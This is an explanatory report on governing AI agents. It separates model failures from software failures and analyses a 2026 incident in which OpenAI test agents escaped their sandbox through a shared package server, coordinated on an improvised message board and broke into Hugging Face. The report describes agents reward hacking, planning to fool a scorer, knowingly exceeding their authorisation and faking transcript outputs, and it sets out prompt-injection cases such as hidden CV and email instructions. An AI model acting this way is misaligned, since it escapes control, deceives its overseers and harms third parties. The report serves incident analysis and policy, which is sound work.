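# Regulating AI Agents: Model Failures, Software Failures and the Instruments Available After a Major Incident

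## What separates a model failure from a software failure in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. It takes a step, gets the result, adjusts its plan and takes another until the task is done or it needs a person's input, whereas a chatbot stops after producing an answer. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent filing the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim through the employer's system. If that system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask whether to fetch the expense policy before it tries again.

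An AI agent can cause harm because the model chose a bad action, because the ordinary software around the model had a bug or was set up badly, or for both reasons. An investigator needs to know which happened in a case like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Regulators need to know too, because software bugs have a long-established routine for private reporting and patching, but a model's behaviour only partly fits that routine.

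### The parts of an agent and who supplies them

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Engineers also call this software the harness. Broken down a little further, an agent has these parts:

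| Part | What it does | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, plans and requests to use tools | The developer that trained it |
| Instructions | Set the agent's role and limits (the "system prompt") and its task | The agent's maker or the deployer writes the system prompt; the user sets the task |
| Tools | Let the agent act, through connectors to mail, files, browsers and so on | The agent's maker or outside companies |
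| Permissions | Determine which tools and data the agent can reach, and which actions need approval | The deployer's administrator or the user |
| Memory | Keeps notes, files and history between sessions | The agent's maker supplies the store; everyday use fills it |
| Sandbox | Isolates the agent's computing environment from outside systems | Whoever hosts the agent |
| Logs | Record inputs, outputs and tool use | Whoever hosts the agent |

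The model layer is the trained model and the behaviour its training produced. The other rows make up the software layer, which is the conventional code and configuration around the model. Instructions are harder to classify because they are written in plain language and take effect only through the model. They still count as configuration because whoever runs the agent can rewrite them without retraining the model. A bad edit can therefore do damage quickly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations in May 2025, after a change to its system prompt.

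These parts rarely come from one company. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, so a tool can come from a firm with which the agent's maker has no dealings. Only nine had public documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation. (Some of the rest may have one and not mention it, as the index uses public information and some correspondence with the companies.)

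*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting supply chain. A developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it and put it into service, a user gives it work, and a recipient is affected by the agent's action without having had any part in it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but doesn't know how people will use it. Deployers are closer to the use but are often smaller and less technically capable. Staufer and colleagues found the same split in HubSpot's Breeze, a product businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will run an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour.

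### Software failures, model failures and compound failures

A software failure is harm caused by a defect or misconfiguration in the code around the model, regardless of the model's goal. Ordinary code can fail in many ways in an agent. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah et al., 2026) sorts 385 real faults into 34 types in 14 categories. These faults arose as developers configured models, tracked state over long runs and called outside services.

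A model failure is a harmful or unauthorised action that comes from how the model behaves, even when the surrounding code works as written. It can happen with or without an attacker. The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the model treats that text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. This works because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including the applicant's line.

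Reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, can happen without an attacker. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning during an evaluation contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass.

A compound failure is an incident that needed both a model failure and a software failure to happen.

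US officials already draw a similar distinction. NIST asked the public only about risks that come from an agent's model: hostile input, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. It excluded risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in how a program checks identities or manages memory. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

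### One leak, three ways

Suppose a small accountancy firm gives its staff an email assistant. A large AI developer trained the model, a software company built the assistant and runs the connector that fetches the mail, and the firm's administrator set the permissions. Confidential messages then reach someone who should not see them.

In the first version, an accountant asks the agent to summarise the weekend's mail. The connector confuses two customers' accounts and returns a law firm's messages, which the model summarises accurately. A more capable model might have noticed that the names were wrong, but by then the messages had already left the law firm's account.

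A model did not have to misbehave for software failures at Asana and Microsoft to put confidential data at risk. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, found a bug in the MCP server that linked its data to AI products and took the server offline. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, the bug could have exposed one organisation's data to users at another, and no outside attack was involved. The feature had been live for about a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. In January 2026 Microsoft's Copilot Chat assistant was processing emails labelled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes the company blaming "a code issue".

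In the second version, a stranger posing as a new client emails the firm. The email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to paste the three most recent messages from the inbox into its reply. When the accountant asks the assistant to answer the email, the model includes the messages. The connector fetches the right mail, and the permissions are no wider than the job requires, since an assistant that answers mail has to read the inbox and reply to whoever wrote.

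In the third version, the accountant wants only a summary. That requires only read access, but months ago the administrator left the assistant with permission to send mail to any address. One incoming message contains a hidden instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outsider (Anthropic uses almost the same instruction as an example). The model follows the instruction, and the software doesn't block the outgoing email.

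EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, looks most like this third version. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues find fault with both the scaffolding and the model. The scaffolding didn't catch the malicious text on its way in or the private data on its way out. The model may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or it may have told them apart and complied anyway. The public advisories don't establish which happened, and finding out would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces.

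### A test for assigning a failure to a layer

The three versions differ in whether correct code would have prevented the harm with the same model, and whether a better-behaved model would have prevented it with the same code.

The confused connector is a software failure because a software fix would have prevented it and better model behavior would not. The stranger's email is a model failure because only better model behavior would have prevented it. Either change would have prevented the third version. With the send permission switched off, the forwarding request fails even if the model follows the hidden text. If the model ignores the hidden text, the surplus permission goes unused. The same is true of any compound failure, because it needs two things to go wrong and preventing either one stops it.

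The same reasoning applies when nobody has planted an instruction. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) discusses cyber evaluations in which agents left their sandbox, and treats these escapes as more than a model error because the sandbox had a way out, the agents kept going after finding it, and oversight of the test environment was weak.

Engineers can sometimes run such a comparison instead of imagining it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) reports results from WildClawBench, a benchmark that keeps the tasks constant and changes the software around the model. GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in the Claude Code harness and 56.8% in the Codex harness. These scores measure success on ordinary tasks rather than rates of harm, and Liu warns against reading them as clean causal estimates. But the benchmark follows the procedure the test calls for, which is to hold one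 layer constant and change the other. To attempt this after a real incident, an investigator would need the logs and the exact model version, which the developer and the deployer usually hold.

The test misses both faults when either one alone would have caused the harm. Suppose the connector had leaked the same three messages that the hidden instruction sent out. Repairing the code alone would have left the messages exposed, and so would improving the model alone, so the answer is no for both layers even though both were broken. The answers are the same when neither layer is at fault, for example when the accountant types the wrong address. An investigator who finds two separate routes to the same harm therefore has to test each route by itself.

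Whether code is correct depends on the standard applied, which makes the distinction harder to draw. The second version is purely a model failure only if a mail assistant may properly read a whole inbox and write back to strangers. David C endorses a stricter rule, under which a model processing text from an outside party should have only that party's privileges. By that rule, the firm's permissions in the second version were already too broad, so both the model and the software failed. As expectations about permissions tighten, some incidents now attributed to the model will also count as software failures, even though the facts are the same.

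### Are the layers only a way of describing things?

There is no agreed set of layers, and a sceptic could argue that they exist only in descriptions of agents. Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment. *The Rise of AI Agents* (Wong and Saade, 2025) divides it into perception, reasoning, action and memory. Liu counts eight layers and presents them as an aid to analysis, without claiming they are a standard.

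The same event can be classed as either a model failure or a software failure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats prompt injection as an authorisation bypass, in which content that entered the system as data gains the authority of an instruction. This places the fault in access control, which is software. Liu describes an agent that kept deleting a security researcher's inbox after being explicitly told to stop. Liu lists this among the risks of the harness, where a mandatory confirmation step could have contained it, although most people would call it a model failure.

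The objection is sound about vocabulary but much weaker when the question is who can make the repair. Whatever the failure is called, the accountancy firm cannot retrain the model but can switch off the send permission the same afternoon, while the developer can retrain the model but probably doesn't know the permission exists. Ezell and colleagues, who use different categories, acknowledge that the boundaries between them are unclear and advise analysts to put each cause where it best points to a useful fix. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) also sorts root causes to guide repairs, assigning infrastructure faults to the operations team, model faults to the machine-learning engineers, and faults in the logic connecting the two to the agent's developers.

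EU law makes a similar division. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the AI Act regulates the model and the system separately, and different companies may owe the duties attached to each. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording who holds each layer, so that liability for a failure can go to whoever controls the layer that failed. A company would not be responsible for layers it cannot control just because it owns the finished agent.

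Compound failures are hard to classify under any scheme that looks for a single cause. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders name the component that failed or through which the harm acted, and then its supplier. This works well for the confused connector, but in the third version of the leak coders would have to choose between the model and the permissions. Reed and colleagues would instead divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, with the regulated business that uses the agent still primarily responsible. In the accountants' case, the firm would be primarily responsible because it controlled the permission. The developer would answer for what it knew about the model's susceptibility to hidden instructions, and the software company for shipping an assistant that could be left with permission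 to write to anyone.

### Four families of instrument

Governments have four main ways to put pressure on these companies. Reporting rules require them to tell an authority about incidents, and sometimes about near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Technical standards set out how to build, test and operate an agent. Liability makes a responsible party pay for harm. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats an AI system as a product and the company that provides it as the manufacturer. Licensing bars a company from developing or releasing a system without a regulator's permission.

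Licences and most standards apply before harm occurs, while liability and incident reports follow it. But the prospect of paying damages can make a company careful in advance, and a report on one incident can help prevent the next. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk effectively once AI acts autonomously, because the people held responsible can neither foresee nor control what it will do. They point out that regulation of self-driving vehicles concentrates on testing and certification before use, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the equivalent of a driving test. An agent that can both file expenses and write code is much harder to examine in advance. Part of the difficulty, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), is that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after someone has connected the model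 to particular tools in a particular setting. Examining the accountants' model before its release, for example, would not have revealed the permission their administrator later left switched on.

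## Which layers failed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with an internal OpenAI test using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known vulnerability in a program into a working attack. The agent proves success by capturing a "flag", a piece of data behind the program's defences. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access.

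The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI let them reach an internal server running Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores packages and fetches new ones from outside. The agents ended up using that server to communicate with each other and to break out.

### Warning signs, April to early July

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It couldn't do this without internet access, so it tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone could upload a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server held a working message board. They built it without exploiting a vulnerability,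 because OpenAI had given them all the same credential, which let them write files to the server.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found another flaw that let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's, and they took control of the server.

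A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out.

After the outage, OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, revoked the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable paths. On 6 July it reported the flaw behind the June takeover to JFrog, and on 7 July it resumed testing. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covered the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant it was.

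### The intrusion and the disclosures

An agent reached the internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the server came online. The agents were now using a separate flaw that nobody had reported. Later that day they set up a new message board by a method that needed only permission to install packages.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with undiscovered flaws in Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran commands on 41 production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

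Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems started a new investigation, and on 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers.

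### What the agents were after

OpenAI then let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at its offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had a copy of the main message board, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw written reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

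OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and broke in to get the test answers. METR found, however, that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. Most of them went into Hugging Face hoping to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was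 not running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

METR's figures on motive come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly sought information about the scorer, and about 30% solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents expressed some interest in both, and METR didn't have time to check the classification carefully. If the finding holds, better protection for the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

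The agents also wrote that they were exceeding their authorization. In one agent's words, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that such reasoning rarely changed what an agent did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

METR spells out most of the investigation's limits. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information, though METR states that no unmarked redaction mattered to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. The investigators couldn't run the research model, and they had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes missed for a while, and they could not rule out that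 it had misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are better supported than the account of motive, because METR could trace a random sample of messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

METR and OpenAI also seem to disagree about how reliable the records are. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, where an agent appeared to run one command but had arranged for a different output. All the examples it found were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. They may be referring to different logs. Anyone trying to determine which layer failed depends on these logs, which the agents were learning to falsify.

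### Causes in the software layer

The undiscovered flaws in Artifactory are the most obvious software cause, but some of the weaknesses came from OpenAI's own choices. It gave agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another a shared credential and a server they could all write to. The rebuilt server may also have been misconfigured. According to JFrog's release notes, cited by the software blog ToolsLib (2026), several of the flaws combine into a critical attack only when a setting called Anonymous Access is on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI's chronology includes successful anonymous requests to the rebuilt server, so the setting was probably on.

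Other companies' software and users contributed too. Hugging Face users had left credentials publicly accessible, and Hugging Face's production servers had exploitable flaws. The agents also relayed traffic through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login.

Monitoring was the other gap. OpenAI had tools that checked models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it used them mostly on internal coding work rather than on research runs like these. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June a different tool worked and staff correctly identified the source, but the run continued. I would not count the decision to continue as a failure of either layer, since neither the code nor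 the model made it.

### Causes in the model layer

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible because the specified vulnerability can't be used to reach the flag. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

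The agents couldn't do the task they were given, so they resorted to reward hacking, a behavior that training had reinforced. OpenAI found an example in its training records, in which an agent was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating, and the probing of infrastructure that went with it, had increased over the training runs that contributed to the research model.

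OpenAI had also trained this model to be persistent, which customers want in an agent on a long job. On ExploitGym the agents rarely gave up. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication also came from training. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to when the tool was switched off. During one of the training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

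### What happened to each repair

| Cause | Layer | Repair | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered flaws in Artifactory | Software | Patched versions and public vulnerability entries | JFrog |
| Shared credential and a server with a path to the internet | Software | Withdrew the credential on 5–6 July; later removed the server from the research sandboxes | OpenAI |
| Stolen Hugging Face credentials | Software | Replaced credentials and cut off access | Hugging Face |
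| No monitoring of reasoning during these evaluations | Software | Extended monitoring to training and evaluations, with staff on call at all hours | OpenAI |
| Reward hacking, persistence and unsanctioned communication | Model | Shut the research model down; announced changes to the training of later models | OpenAI |

JFrog handled the flaws in Artifactory through an established process, publishing fixes and entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. By 31 July the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL, listed 13 of the flaws.

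At the end of July, neither company had confirmed which of the published flaws the agents had used, according to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*. But CVE-2026-65616 very closely fits the flaw that OpenAI reported on 6 July. OpenCVE's *Potential privilege escalation to JFrog administrator privileges* (2026) describes it as letting an ordinary user obtain an administrator's token and gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10. JFrog reserved the number on 22 July and published the entry on 27 July, two weeks after the intrusion had ended. The entry listed no known exploitation when it appeared. If the match is right, that was wrong, because agents had been exploiting the flaw inside OpenAI since 26 June.

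NCSC-NL makes the opposite error. It says OpenAI reported that a model had exploited all 13 flaws to reach the internet, but OpenAI's statement mentions one flaw used for that purpose, plus others that its models identified during the review.

OpenAI's technical report identifies only one Artifactory flaw by number, CVE-2026-66384, which isn't among the Dutch 13. Agents began using it on 9 July to tamper with software stored on OpenAI's own server, but OpenAI says this played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The version numbers in AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)* suggest that JFrog needed a further release to fix it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to Rankiteo's *JFrog*, which relays a SecurityWeek report.

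JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the episode as a success, in which OpenAI had a "fully patched system" within two days of the first security event. OpenAI's dates make this hard to accept except in a narrow sense. The rebuilt server was protected against the flaw OpenAI knew about, but the agents got through it on 8 July using another that OpenAI had not yet discovered.

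On 6 July OpenAI could report a software defect to JFrog and expect a fix, but it had no equivalent process for correcting the behaviour of a model that had spent weeks learning to cheat, probe its surroundings and recruit help. Testing resumed the next day with the same research model on a repaired server. OpenAI notes that this model had been in training while the first message board and the internet access were available, so the earlier breaches may have taught it some of what it did in July.

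OpenAI dealt with the model mainly by withdrawing it. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the workloads that used this family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. Its longer-term plans include penalising unsafe behaviour during training and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene. These measures may well help, but outsiders cannot look up a version number to confirm that a later model has the fix.

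### Infrastructure error or alignment failure?

The incident can be seen as an ordinary infrastructure error. OpenAI told agents to attack software, turned off the usual safeguards, gave them a writable server with a route to the internet and kept going after an alarm. JFrog leans towards this view when it calls the speed of repair the leading factor in security, although it adds that agents need extra layers of defence. The same agents would never have reached Hugging Face if the sandbox had been sealed, which also supports this view.

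But patching alone would not have sealed it. The package server would have needed to be free of undiscovered flaws, which no vendor can promise, and even then the agents could have built their message board, which did not depend on a flaw. Removing the server, as OpenAI did after 20 July, is a much better answer, but it only works for agents that don't need the connection.

Two events in May also fit this reading poorly. The agent that tried to break out on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, so instructions to hack can't explain it. On 26 May, in an unrelated run, agents with web access through an approved gateway found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository and a relay on the platform. They didn't need a flaw in Artifactory to do this. A stricter gateway might have stopped them, but the decision to use other people's credentials came from the model.

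A competing explanation is that alignment failed, meaning the model did not act as its developers intended. OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario". Better alignment would also have prevented the break-in, because an agent that reported its task as impossible, or stopped at the limit of what it was allowed to attack, would not have exploited any of the flaws.

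An experiment OpenAI ran afterwards is the best argument against blaming the model alone. OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that its commercial coding product uses, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Since instructions count as configuration, a good part of the remedy may lie outside the trained model. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test setup. A hundredfold drop in tendency also may not mean a hundredfold drop in risk, because one badly behaved agent can be enough when a large group shares a message board. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others then followed its lead.

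Both the sandbox and the model failed, and either a sealed sandbox or a better-behaved model would have prevented the intrusion. The diagnosis still affects how the next test is run. A tester who sees only an infrastructure error will restart once the known flaw is closed, as OpenAI did on 7 July. If the tester also sees an alignment failure, they would want to know whether the agents will look for another flaw, and by that date there were two months of evidence that they would.

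### Similar incidents

More than one model was involved. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model, from the same family as its then-forthcoming Astra, found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to gain administrator access again. That day, agents got deep into OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. In another run the same day, agents exploited a Linux flaw that already had a CVE identifier, which shows that publicly listing a flaw does not protect a machine that nobody has updated. OpenAI also found that agents in other evaluations had used exposed credentials to access a few accounts on outside services.

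OpenAI disclosed further incidents later in 2026, including one involving the Australian Medicare statistics portal. Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents. METR notes reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and it cites an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

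## How are software vulnerabilities found, disclosed and fixed, and what does the law require?

When OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July 2026, it followed a process that software companies have used for decades. Whoever finds a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker can exploit, tells the software's maker. The maker fixes it, and customers install the fix. Until recently, this process was voluntary for most products. Since September 2026, EU law has required makers to report some vulnerabilities within 24 hours, while the main US reporting rule is still awaiting approval.

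### One flaw from discovery to repair

To fix the Artifactory flaw, probably CVE-2026-65616, JFrog's engineers had to be able to reproduce it. Conventional code usually allows this because the same request to the same version with the same settings produces the same result. Faults that depend on exact timing are harder to reproduce, so they often take longer to fix.

OpenAI followed a practice called coordinated disclosure by telling JFrog privately. This gives the maker time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The finder usually also sets a date for publication, so that the maker can't delay the fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. Coordinated disclosure depends on having a maker to tell. JFrog sells Artifactory and has a security team, but volunteers wrote much of the code inside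 commercial products, and some of that code no longer has an active maintainer.

JFrog also published a CVE entry for the flaw. Several hundred organisations can issue CVE identifiers, many of them software companies numbering flaws in their own products. The identifier lets JFrog, its customers and a government agency be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The entry lists the affected versions, which helps only if a version number refers to the same code on every machine.

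To test a repair, engineers repeat the original attack on the changed code to confirm that it fails, then check that nothing else has broken. The maker releases the new version with an advisory, a notice that lists the vulnerable versions and explains what customers should do. Customers who run their own copy still have to install the new version. Until they do, the release may leave them worse off, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the maker fixed.

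The US agency CISA then adds some flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE identifier and a clear remedy, such as an update, and there is reliable evidence of exploitation. A 2021 directive gave federal civilian agencies a deadline for dealing with each listed flaw, and many private companies use the list to decide what to patch first. The catalogue includes CVE-2026-66384, another of the Artifactory flaws.

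### How a severity score is calculated

Most CVE entries come with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and each answer has a numerical weight. CVE-2026-65616, which can turn an ordinary Artifactory account into an administrator's, has a published score of 8.8. Under version 3.1 of the system, these answers fit the flaw's description and produce that score:

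| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need first? | An ordinary account | 0.62 |
| Does another person have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | High | 0.56 |

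An eighth question is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component's own authority. If it doesn't, the last three weights combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915, and multiplying by 6.42 gives an impact of 5.87. The first four give an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. The two add up to 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8 under the standard. The constants look arbitrary because the designers fitted them to a table of severity rankings that experts had already agreed on.

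Changing one answer can change the severity rating. If the attacker had needed no account, 0.85 would replace 0.62 and the score would be 9.8, moving the flaw from "high" to "critical".

The basic CVSS score measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is, and it rates each flaw alone. Both limits mattered at OpenAI. The shared credential gave every agent the ordinary account that the attack required. Several of the other Artifactory flaws are far more dangerous in combination, which a customer reading the scores one at a time could miss. Customers can adjust CVSS scores for their own circumstances, but they have to work out the adjustments themselves.

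### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act makes much of this routine a legal requirement for "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in such a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". The duty to report vulnerabilities covers only those that are *actively exploited*, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used one against a system without its owner's permission. According to TechTarget, this excludes routine bugs and vulnerabilities that the maker patches before anyone exploits them.

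Makers must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network.

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026:

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
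| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround being available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The early warning can be brief. Within 72 hours, the maker must describe the general nature of the problem and any measures users can take. The final report on a vulnerability covers its severity, its impact, the fix and whatever the maker knows about the attacker. A final report on an incident must give the likely root cause.

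A maker files once, through an online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the filing goes to the national response team in the country where the maker has its main EU establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team passes the filing to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, though it may delay this on security grounds. The maker must also tell affected users. If the maker is too slow, the response team can tell them instead.

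ENISA's platform opened on the day the reporting duties began (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The deadlines run from the moment a maker becomes aware, which the Commission, in its guidance, takes to mean that an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. The platform doesn't yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act, so in a dispute companies would have to prove it from their own records. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, although the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities to follow it.

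The events of July happened before these rules applied, but they show a problem with the wording. OpenAI's agents exploited Artifactory on OpenAI's own servers and exceeded their authorisation, so the condition about the owner's permission is probably met. It is much less clear that the agents were a "malicious actor", since no person wanted the attack and most of the agents were trying to fool a scorer. A maker in JFrog's position could argue that no reportable exploitation had occurred until the agents, or somebody else, attacked an outside company. The severe-incident rules may cover such a case, because they require the maker to state whether it *suspects* a malicious or unlawful act, which implies that incidents without such an act can also count.

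If the duty had applied to the flaw OpenAI reported on 6 July, and JFrog had known that day about the exploitation, the authorities would have been warned by 7 July, 20 days before the public entry appeared. But an early warning would probably not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents escaped the rebuilt server through a different flaw.

Most of the act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A maker will have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must list the product's main software components, accept reports under a published disclosure policy and fix vulnerabilities "without delay". When it finds a flaw in someone else's component, it must tell whoever maintains that component and share any fix it has written. Once an update is available, the maker must publish details of the vulnerability,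 but if publishing immediately would be too risky, it can wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

These duties last for a support period that reflects how long the product is expected to be in use. The minimum is five years, or the expected lifetime if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later. Updates must be free unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a custom-made product.

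For products already on sale before December 2027, the reporting duties apply now, but the rest of the act will apply only if the maker substantially modifies them. So if attackers are exploiting a connector that was released in 2026 and hasn't been substantially modified, its maker must tell the authorities and its users within the deadlines, but the act doesn't require the maker to fix it.

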